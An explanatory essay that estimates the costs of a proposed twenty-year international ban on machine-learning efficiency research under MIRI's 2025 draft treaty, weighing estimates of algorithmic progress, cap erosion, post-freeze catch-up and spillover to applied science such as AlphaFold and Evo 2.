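# What a decades-long freeze on machine learning efficiency research would cost

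## What a freeze would forbid, what it would permit, and why it is proposed

A freeze on machine learning efficiency research is a legal ban, lasting twenty years or more, on work that lets an AI system reach a given ability with less computation. Its supporters propose it as part of a wider halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. No government has adopted such a ban. The most detailed version is a draft treaty from November 2025, written by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

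### Compute and efficiency

Developers make a modern AI model by starting with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and running an automated process that tunes them on large amounts of data. The total number of arithmetic operations in that process is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, according to the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

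Two teams with the same compute can produce very different models, because one may have better algorithms or better data. Efficiency research is the search for such improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who argue for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give some examples in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* on the book's companion website. One is FlashAttention, which rearranges a common calculation to suit the design of AI chips. Another is mixture-of-experts, a model design that uses only some of the parameters for each word. Better chips help in a different way, by cutting the price and electricity use of each operation rather than the number of operations.

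A simple formula captures how compute and algorithms combine. Let C be training compute and A the efficiency of current methods relative to some starting year. A model's ability then depends, roughly, on the product

effective compute = C × A.

A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency improves a model's ability about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. A compute cap legally limits the compute used to train any one model but lets algorithmic efficiency keep growing.

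### What the draft agreement forbids

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligence permanently. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting. The bill targets AI systems and their capabilities, and its pause on other advanced AI is temporary, so it is not a freeze in the sense used here; the MIRI draft comes much closer.

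Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of training worldwide. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval. The developer would submit its code, its data and a compute estimate, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. These runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, since many of them have already passed the main cap and their developers have released the parameters for anyone to download.

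The cap is lower than the amount of training compute leading developers were already using when the team wrote it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, of which OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first. People could keep running these models but could not train successors at the same scale.

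Article VIII deals with research. It restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and it names four kinds of restricted research:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop such systems;
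- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds;
- advances in the fabrication of AI chips and their components;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division, part of the coalition's technical body, would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but the state would have to monitor it and open it to the division's review. Banned research would have to stop, and states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply tools for it. The division could later move the line between the classes, subject to veto by the United States or China. The draft's commentary leaves little doubt that efficiency work would be banned. It describes the chip-design clause as a ban, and under it the prohibition on algorithms would cover "all research that might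 make AIs more efficient to train". That is considerably wider than the article, which uses the word "dramatically". A lawyer reading only the article might allow research into small efficiency gains, while an official following the commentary would stop it, so the losses from the freeze depend a good deal on which reading prevails.

### What it leaves legal

The second paragraph of Article VIII exempts applied research. It permits and encourages AI work on specific applications, naming medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and task-specific robotics, provided the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A separate clause lets the technical body authorise training runs above the cap for activities it considers safe, with self-driving vehicles and medical technology among the examples.

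Existing AI services would also continue. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, though the coalition could limit annual output to enough to replace ageing chips and expand the supply modestly. Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, which according to MIRI is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, would be monitored.

Under the freeze, a hospital could keep using a 2025 chatbot, and a drug-discovery group could keep developing a model that predicts how molecules bind. But the group's chips would stop improving, because AI chips serve every application and the exemption does not obviously cover chip design. If its training run passed 10^22 FLOP, the group could use only listed techniques, so any new architecture it invented would have to wait for approval. If that architecture also improved chatbots, the group's work might no longer be exempt.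 Judging whether the exemption would hold up under these pressures requires evidence about how applied AI is made.

### Why the proposers want more than a cap

The proposers argue mainly that a compute cap alone would fail. Scher and colleagues start from an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued under a fixed cap, A in the formula above would triple annually. After log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run a hundred times larger done at the start. Sixteen H100s could then train in a week an ability that had first taken them two years.

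Regulators could lower the cap every year, and the draft lets its technical body adjust the thresholds. But to keep up with a threefold annual fall in the compute required, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, within ten years. That would leave it near 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, about five hours' work for a single H100. Inspectors cannot find one chip in an office the way they can find a data centre, from its power lines and heat. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers at all, and add that it would be "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

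The proposers also worry that a large breakthrough might come without the warning that steady progress gives. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. They also fear that an approach other than deep learning, the current method of training large networks, might need so little compute that it would fall below any threshold. With more efficient chips, a secret data centre draws less electricity and is easier to hide.

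Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case more bluntly in *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They call better algorithms "just as deadly as better hardware" and warn that once ordinary computers can train powerful AI, prevention would have to be more oppressive and would fail sooner. They accept that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about algorithms in private, but claim that a ban on publishing new ones would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, leaving few enough for police and intelligence agencies to handle. They give no data for the 99.9 percent figure.

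The argument is right that anyone who wants a compute cap to hold for decades must either slow efficiency gains or accept increasingly intrusive monitoring. It does not establish that a cap is needed, and it is weaker if efficiency gains slow on their own or turn out to depend on large training runs that the cap already forbids.

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) denies that closing 5 percent of AI research would prevent 5 percent of the deaths. In Yudkowsky's view, everyone would still die, slightly later, so a halt has to work everywhere or it achieves almost nothing. This matters for comparing benefits with costs, because a freeze that didn't work everywhere would still shut laboratories and delay useful work, but on his account it would delay the deaths only a little.

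### Why the ban might last decades

Supporters propose such a long halt because they think alignment is hard. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially", but think it might not be enough. Since nobody knows how long a solution will take, they prefer an agreement that can last for decades and that leaders can end early if things go well. They also want time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power.

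Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions are demanding. They include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. The list has no end date, so twenty years is an assumption made for estimation, and a freeze could be much shorter or longer.

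Yudkowsky and Soares also favor patience because they doubt that today's researchers can tell a real alignment solution from an attractive mistake. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they suggest using biotechnology to make some people a step or two more intelligent than Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. A large number of such researchers might then solve alignment, given "years or decades to work on the problem". In a passage quoted in the forum post *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, Yudkowsky guesses that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would settle on a plausible non-solution and kill everyone at the end.

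If enhancement means editing the genes of embryos, the wait would be long, because a child born at the start of the freeze would not begin research until about age twenty. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* therefore described the approach as a hope on the scale of decades. Methods that worked on adults could be quicker. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they invite people who dislike it to support the halt anyway.

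One objection is that AI could do the alignment research, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers had a detailed plan and acted with far more caution than they do now. They would not bet on it, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and systems strong enough might already be dangerous. A review in Lawfare raises a more basic objection, that the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on open questions about how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Someone who shares those doubts will see less reason for a long ban, and may see none for a ban on research.

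### What the proposers concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt agreement they propose "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They expect it to give up the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, although fewer than they see on the present course. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope the restriction will do negligible collateral damage outside AI, but admit that it may have to be somewhat broad within the field.

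They accept these costs because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. They also advise world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, which requires an estimate of what each year of the freeze would cost.

### Three cases for the estimates

The same treaty text could lead to very different losses, depending on how well the exemption works, so it helps to run every estimate three times.

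In the **narrow case**, the exemption holds fully, so applied AI research continues as it would have without the freeze. Society loses only what better and cheaper general-purpose AI and better AI chips would have added.

In the **spillover case**, some permitted work stops despite the exemption, either because it depended on banned research or because researchers and funders avoid a field where a misjudgement could lead to criminal charges.

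In the **broad case** all progress in AI abilities stops, although people keep using the systems they have.

Some proponents of a freeze make the broad case themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It site that because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Legislation could have the same effect. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the Sanders-Casar bill outlaws any system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research, and that its sponsors say today's models can already do that. Scher and colleagues designed their rules around training because the models of 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that once models could do so,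 governments would also have to control how people run AI. Reason reports that in November 2026 the evaluator METR attributed most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement to the use of AI in research. A freeze negotiated now might therefore have to go further than Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft.

The three cases fit one formula. Let G be the benefit that progress in general-purpose AI and chips would have brought, let S be the benefit from progress in applied AI, and let s be the share of applied progress that the freeze destroys. Then

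loss = G + s × S,

with s = 0 in the narrow case, s = 1 in the broad case and something in between for spillover. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI progress would save a million lives over twenty years, 400,000 of them through general-purpose AI and 600,000 through applied research. The narrow loss is 400,000 lives and the broad loss is a million. With s at 0.3, the spillover loss is 580,000.

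### How to measure the loss

A cost-benefit analysis of the freeze compares the world with the freeze to a baseline, which is what would happen without it. The forgone benefit is the difference between the two. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and researchers using AI would find a drug that halves the deaths in year 10 without a freeze, but in year 15 with one. The forgone benefit is 50,000 lives a year for five years, or 250,000 lives. A comparison of the world before and after the freeze would miss this loss, because deaths also fall under the freeze, but five years later.

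The baseline for estimating the benefits lost to a freeze has to include the medical progress that would happen without any AI, or the estimate will overstate AI's contribution. The baseline also has to account for the possibility that the freeze's supporters are right, since a drug that arrives in year 10 saves nobody if superintelligence has killed everyone in year 8. The cleanest method is to estimate the lost benefits assuming humanity survives, then account for the chance of extinction separately, to avoid counting the same risk twice.

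To compare lives with money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which adds up what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The name misleads many people into thinking it puts a price on a particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that is the value of a statistical life. Richer people can pay more, so the figure rises with income. A global estimate must therefore either value lives in poor countries less or use one figure for everyone, which is a moral choice as much as a technical one. Some analysts count life-years instead, which gives more weight to saving a child than to saving a 90-year-old.

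Discounting converts future sums into today's terms. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t now. At 3 percent, $100 in twenty years is worth about $55 today, and at 7 percent it is worth about $26. Two reasons to discount are that money invested today grows and that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Neither reason shows that a death in 2046 is less bad than a death in 2026, and many philosophers deny that it is. It is therefore sensible to state the number of forgone lives without a discount before converting it into money.

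Present value is the sum of the discounted amounts. A freeze that costs $1 billion at the end of each year for twenty years has an undiscounted cost of $20 billion. Its present value is about $14.9 billion at 3 percent and $10.6 billion at 7 percent.

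## How much efficiency progress would be lost

To estimate G, the benefit that better general-purpose AI and chips would have brought, an analyst first needs a baseline for how fast AI would have become cheaper to train and run without the ban on efficiency research. Forecasters usually start from the past rate. Published figures for that rate range from about 1.3 to 60 times a year, and much of the gap exists because they measure different things.

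### How researchers measure efficiency

Some researchers measure efficiency progress by picking a level of ability, such as a score on a standard test (a benchmark), and finding the least training compute anyone had used to reach it by each date. If that was 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and 10^23 in 2025, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Others fit an equation linking ability, compute and release date across many models, and calculate the annual gain from it. A few teams train small models with and without a given technique and compare how much compute each needs.

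The first two methods depend on thin data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed the evidence in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) and found a case where a line through a handful of models implied a gain of 30,000 times a year. Fitted equations can rest on false assumptions. One of Ho's own assumed that every company has equally good methods at any given date, and a critic argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the equation implied.

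### The main estimates

Scher and colleagues base their case for restricting research on an estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval for that yearly factor is 1.5 to 64.

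That work covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also put much effort into post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which captures some post-training gains, and its main estimate is that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In the 2026 review, Ho tried to account for all of post-training and estimated a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, but added that this guess might change from one day to the next.

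The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures catch-up progress, the rate at which the training compute needed to match an existing ability falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, the estimate is a factor of 16 a year using the median across ability levels, or 60 using a weighted average. The forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. Developers who are catching up have an advantage because they can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for 3 percent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

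People who use AI care more about what it costs to run than what it costs to train. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and late 2025. The decline was much faster for strong models (31 times a year) than for weak ones (1.7 times). To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the researchers looked only at models that any company can download and host, since competition keeps the markup on those low, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a decline of about 3 times a year. This figure doesn't confirm the 2024 one, which measures progress in training models rather than running them. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation.

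Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled one estimate of efficiency gains in running models with three for training them and got about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5, but noted that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The best estimate of what a freeze would lose depends on the benefit in question. A hospital that wants cheaper transcription gains from falling running costs and from catch-up, while a laboratory waiting for a model that can do something new needs progress at the frontier, which catch-up figures do not measure.

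### Where the gains came from

If efficiency had risen tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two models' algorithms do not look very different.

The 2024 estimate implies that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to attribute that gain to individual changes. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model at a time, such as the way it encodes word order or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, they gave a factor of 7.9 on small models,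 less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting up text still left the total below 100.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one, so its advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets, and estimated the gain from the transformer at 352 times.

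The team identified one other scale-dependent change. In 2020 researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, and in 2022 another group corrected it. By 2023 the correction contributed a factor of about 3.7, and everything else the team counted contributed 2.6. Multiplying these by the factor for the first scale-dependent change gives a gain of roughly 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. In logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this reconstructed gain.

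The extrapolation is very long. Ho pointed out that an earlier version, which went to 10^23 FLOP, covered five orders of magnitude and that the scale dependence might itself change over that range. The team reports that the two changes' combined share stays above half when the gap between the curves' slopes varies by 25 percent either way. But the reconstruction falls short of the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5 and doesn't extend to reasoning models. The team also ran no experiments on data.

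That last omission could matter a lot. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better mainly because of its training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text they select or generate for the tasks they care about, and they pay doctors and other experts to write examples. Millidge offers this as a judgement from experience rather than a measurement.

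Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the separate contributions of data and training recipes on small models. They took a public recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the oldest, against 3.7-fold for the newest recipe. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that clean data may help small models more than large ones, and that much work on recipes made very large training runs possible, a benefit their test cannot detect. They also note that most of the gain came from better selection of the same web pages, which cannot go on forever.

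Another clue comes from nanochat, a project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* roughly divides this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips and 8 from data. Excluding hardware, the saving is a hundredfold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year. The essay, whose author reports no experience in training language models, estimates that learning algorithms have improved by only about 30 percent a year since the transformer.

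Work on data would be hard to write into a ban. It is efficiency research as defined here, but a company that pays a thousand physicians to write example answers for AI training is not obviously doing research. If the ban missed such work, society would lose less from the ban, and AI abilities would keep growing under the cap.

### How quickly a cap would erode

At the proposers' rate of threefold a year, four years of progress would cut the compute required for an ability by a factor of 81 (3^4), from the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The table shows how long a hundredfold reduction would take at each of the main rates.

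| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Years to a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1.7 to 1.1 |
| Ho | Training as a whole, best guess | 10 times | 2.0 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 6.2 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 10.2 |
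| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* | Learning algorithms only, since 2018 | 1.3 times | 17.6 |

None of these rates can continue for the length of a freeze. Twenty years of progress at 3 times a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Training a model near the 2025 state of the art would then take about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 chip could do in a third of a second. That is enough to train a model with ten million parameters on about five million tokens (words or pieces of words), by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. It is very hard to see how a model that small could absorb the knowledge of a modern chatbot from so little text.

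A usable baseline therefore has to assume that progress slows at some point. Suppose progress starts at 3 times a year and its pace, in orders of magnitude per year, halves every five years. Over twenty years the gain is then about 1,700-fold instead of 3.5 billion-fold, and a hundredfold fall takes a little over six years. The five-year halving is an assumption, and analysts should try other rates. If the baseline includes no slowdown, it will show enormous losses from the freeze and an equally enormous threat to the cap, both produced by the extrapolation.

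The fact that some efficiency gains depend on scale is a reason to expect less erosion under a cap than the headline rates suggest. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018, discovered nothing afterwards and trained bigger models every year, their efficiency relative to the LSTM would still have appeared to rise each year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. A cap would end that kind of progress without any ban on research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a hard limit on training runs would hold better than MIRI's draft assumes, and that there is therefore less need to ban and monitor research. Working from the earlier version of the MIT paper, Forethought estimates that with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the requirement would have halved roughly every 13 months rather than every 7 or 8. Almost all of that slower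 progress comes from the one-time switch to the transformer.

Supporters of a ban also have evidence. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models. He found that about half could have emerged even if no research project had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, an amount far below the draft's cap. The experiments in the original transformer paper took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

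These results are compatible because Barnett counted how many ideas researchers could have found with little compute, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much those ideas improved efficiency at different scales. A cap would leave many ideas within reach, though most would probably bring small gains. It would not reliably prevent another discovery like the transformer, which took little compute to find, and one such discovery could undo several years of the cap's protection. A supporter of the ban can reasonably give that possibility more weight than the average rate of progress.

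MIRI's catch-up figure is also the most direct measure of erosion, since it tracks how fast the compute needed for an existing ability falls. It probably overstates the long-run danger, because catch-up depends partly on having larger models to learn from. Under a cap, developers could distil existing models, so erosion might be very fast for the first year or two. After that, they would have no stronger models to distil, and further gains would have to come from new ideas or new data.

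### The cap and the ban, together and apart

The whole package causes a larger loss than the research ban alone. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. This example starts with a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and follows its effective compute, C × A, for four years.

| Case | Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
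|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 625 | 81 | 50,625 |
| Cap only, efficiency keeps its pace | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Cap only, efficiency slows to 1.57 times a year | 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Cap and ban | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Together, the cap and the ban reduce effective compute by 4.7 orders of magnitude. If efficiency would have kept improving at the same pace under the cap, the ban accounts for 1.9 of those orders of magnitude, or 41 percent. If progress would have slowed to the rate that Patel and Han measured, the ban accounts for 0.8, or 17 percent. The actual joint loss would be larger than in this example because the leading models are already above the cap.

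*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) implies an even smaller added loss. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI abilities. If total compute stopped growing, progress would eventually fade, and a ban would prevent little further progress. The authors acknowledge that this dependence on compute is a contestable assumption. The MIRI draft limits chip production, but researchers could still divert existing chips from other uses to experiments.

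Someone deciding whether to sign the whole agreement should use the joint loss. A government that already accepts the cap and is considering only the research article should use the added loss. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a milder alternative to that article: a limit and a progressive tax on the compute that companies spend on research, without a ban on ideas.

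The same efficiency gains that would benefit society would also erode the cap, so the faster they would have come without the ban, the more society loses to the ban and the more the cap depends on it. It is therefore hard to argue consistently that society would lose almost nothing to the ban and that the cap would quickly fail without it. The two claims could both be true if a dangerous ability lay just beyond what the cap allows, so that even a small gain mattered a great deal. They could also both be true if efficiency gains brought few practical benefits, since a tenfold rise in effective compute does not save ten times as many lives.

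### Gains that would continue anyway

Existing AI would keep spreading during a freeze, so the benefits of that spread are not part of the loss. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 hospitals use an AI tool that prevents five deaths a year in each. Ten years later, 800 hospitals use it. Without a freeze, a better version would by then prevent eight deaths a year in each hospital, or 6,400 in total. With the freeze, the old version would prevent 4,000, so the loss is 2,400 lives a year. Comparing the 6,400 with today's 1,000 would give 5,400, which overstates the loss by the 3,000 additional lives a year that the old tool would save anyway as it spread.

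A freeze could also slow the tool's spread, since cheaper tools reach more users. If high running costs limited the tool to 600 hospitals, it would prevent 3,000 deaths a year and the loss would rise to 3,400. *The Price of Progress* identifies competition between providers, new algorithms and more efficient chips among the causes of falling prices. Of these, only competition would continue under the freeze. Companies could probably still use known methods to distil existing large models into cheaper ones, within the draft's limits on training, so prices should keep falling for a while.

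### Catching up after the freeze

Most discoveries that a freeze prevents would be late rather than lost forever. How late depends on what happens after it ends. Let T be the length of the freeze in years and k the speed of progress afterwards, as a multiple of the normal speed. If progress stops entirely during the freeze, the world is T years behind at the end of it and catches up in

T / (k − 1) years.

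If progress resumed at its normal speed after a twenty-year freeze, it would stay twenty years behind where it would otherwise have been. At twice the normal speed, it would catch up in twenty years, and at three times the normal speed, in ten.

Suppose society loses one unit of benefit per year for each year it is behind. During a twenty-year freeze, the lag grows steadily from zero to twenty years, for a total loss of 200 units. Recovery afterward adds 100 units to the loss if progress runs at three times the normal speed, or 200 if it runs at twice the normal speed. With no catch-up, the first thirty years after the freeze add 600, so an estimate that stops when the freeze ends can miss most of the loss.

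Several things favour a quick recovery. Many algorithmic ideas take little computation to test. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took a negligible amount, although the catalogue leaves out failed experiments. Scale-dependent ideas may also be easier to recognise later. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, so a late discovery can bring a larger immediate gain. Opponents of pauses often add that chips improve during a pause, so progress leaps ahead when it ends. *Pause For Thought*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses this as "compute overhang". It applies less to the MIRI draft, which would also restrict chip design and production.

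For the same reason, chips would probably recover more slowly than algorithms. According to Barnett, new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A twenty-year ban on teaching and publishing would also leave few working researchers with practical experience, and suddenly adding staff might not make up for that. In a July 2026 report, summarised on its *AI software progress* page, Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

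The draft's conditions for ending the halt suggest a slow restart, with a single monitored project that proceeds cautiously. If that project built safe superintelligence, it might recover the lost ground very quickly, and k could be far above three. If it moved at an ordinary pace, k would be close to one. Supporters of a freeze can reply that a delayed discovery can still be made later, whereas a published algorithm cannot be taken back. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. This is a good reason to treat a delay in technology as recoverable, but it does not apply to the patients who die waiting for that technology.

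## Whether exemptions would protect applied science

The most disputed quantity in the formula for the loss, G + s × S, is s, the share of applied progress that a freeze would destroy. Applied researchers might run out of new general methods to borrow, and approvals, inspections and the threat of prosecution might drive some of them away. Today's scientific models provide evidence about borrowing, and past restrictions show how scientists respond to legal limits.

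### What scientific models borrow

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model from the same year, forecasts global weather up to fifteen days ahead. Both use attention, the transformer's method for letting each part of an input draw on the others. Both also use diffusion, in which a model learns to turn random noise into a plausible result step by step.

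| Component | Origin | AlphaFold 3 | GenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Language models | Relates parts of molecules | Relates points on a global mesh |
| Diffusion | Image generation | Places the atoms | Produces a range of possible forecasts |
| Faster attention code | Language models | In the released code | In the released code |
| Low-precision arithmetic | General AI and chip design | 16-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers in its predecessor, GraphCast |
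| Distillation | General AI | Trains partly on structures an earlier model predicted | None |
| Chips | Chip industry | Nvidia's AI chips | Google's AI chips |
| Training data | The field itself | Decades of laboratory measurements of protein structure | A European reconstruction of past weather |
| Specialised design | The field itself | Comparison of related proteins, geometric constraints | A mesh fitted to the globe, starting conditions from physics-based systems |

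Most of the rows come from general AI, but the number of rows doesn't measure how much AlphaFold depended on it. AlphaFold could not have existed without the laboratory measurements. Under a freeze, biologists would keep the transformer and the other borrowed methods, which already exist, but would lose whatever general AI researchers would have invented next.

That loss would build up slowly, because applied fields take a few years to adopt new general methods. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and protein models built on it appeared by 2019. Diffusion began to produce good images in 2020, and GenCast and AlphaFold 3 used it three to four years later. When a freeze began, scientists would therefore still have general methods they had not yet tried.

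Some progress in applied models owes little to new architectures. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that ESM2-150M, a small protein model that Meta released in 2022, took about 10^21 FLOP to train, a sixth of the figure for the older ProtBERT. It attributes the saving to better data selection and training recipes. Biologists can keep improving how they select protein sequences under a freeze. Training recipes are at greater risk from a freeze because biology often reuses the designs of language models, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey of nearly a hundred models.

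### An applied project that did efficiency research

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, shows how hard it can be to separate a project's permitted components from its banned ones. It learns by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence, as a chatbot learns by predicting the next word. *AI for Biologists* (2026) notes that this approach makes the Evo models well suited to generating new sequences.

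In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a DNA model that borrows attention from language models, along with a method for encoding position and the practice of training on short sequences before long ones. Their own field supplied 8.8 trillion letters of curated DNA and the knowledge of how to use them. Training on long sequences from the raw genomes of complex organisms had worked badly because most of that DNA lies outside genes. The team therefore concentrated on regions in and near genes, and gave repetitive stretches a tenth of the normal weight.

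They also needed a model that could read a million letters at once, which takes a transformer a great deal of computation. Their solution, StripedHyena 2, combines attention with convolutions, which need less computation. At the size of the largest Evo 2 model, it trained up to 1.3 times faster than a well-optimised transformer on sequences of 16,000 letters, and up to three times faster on sequences of a million.

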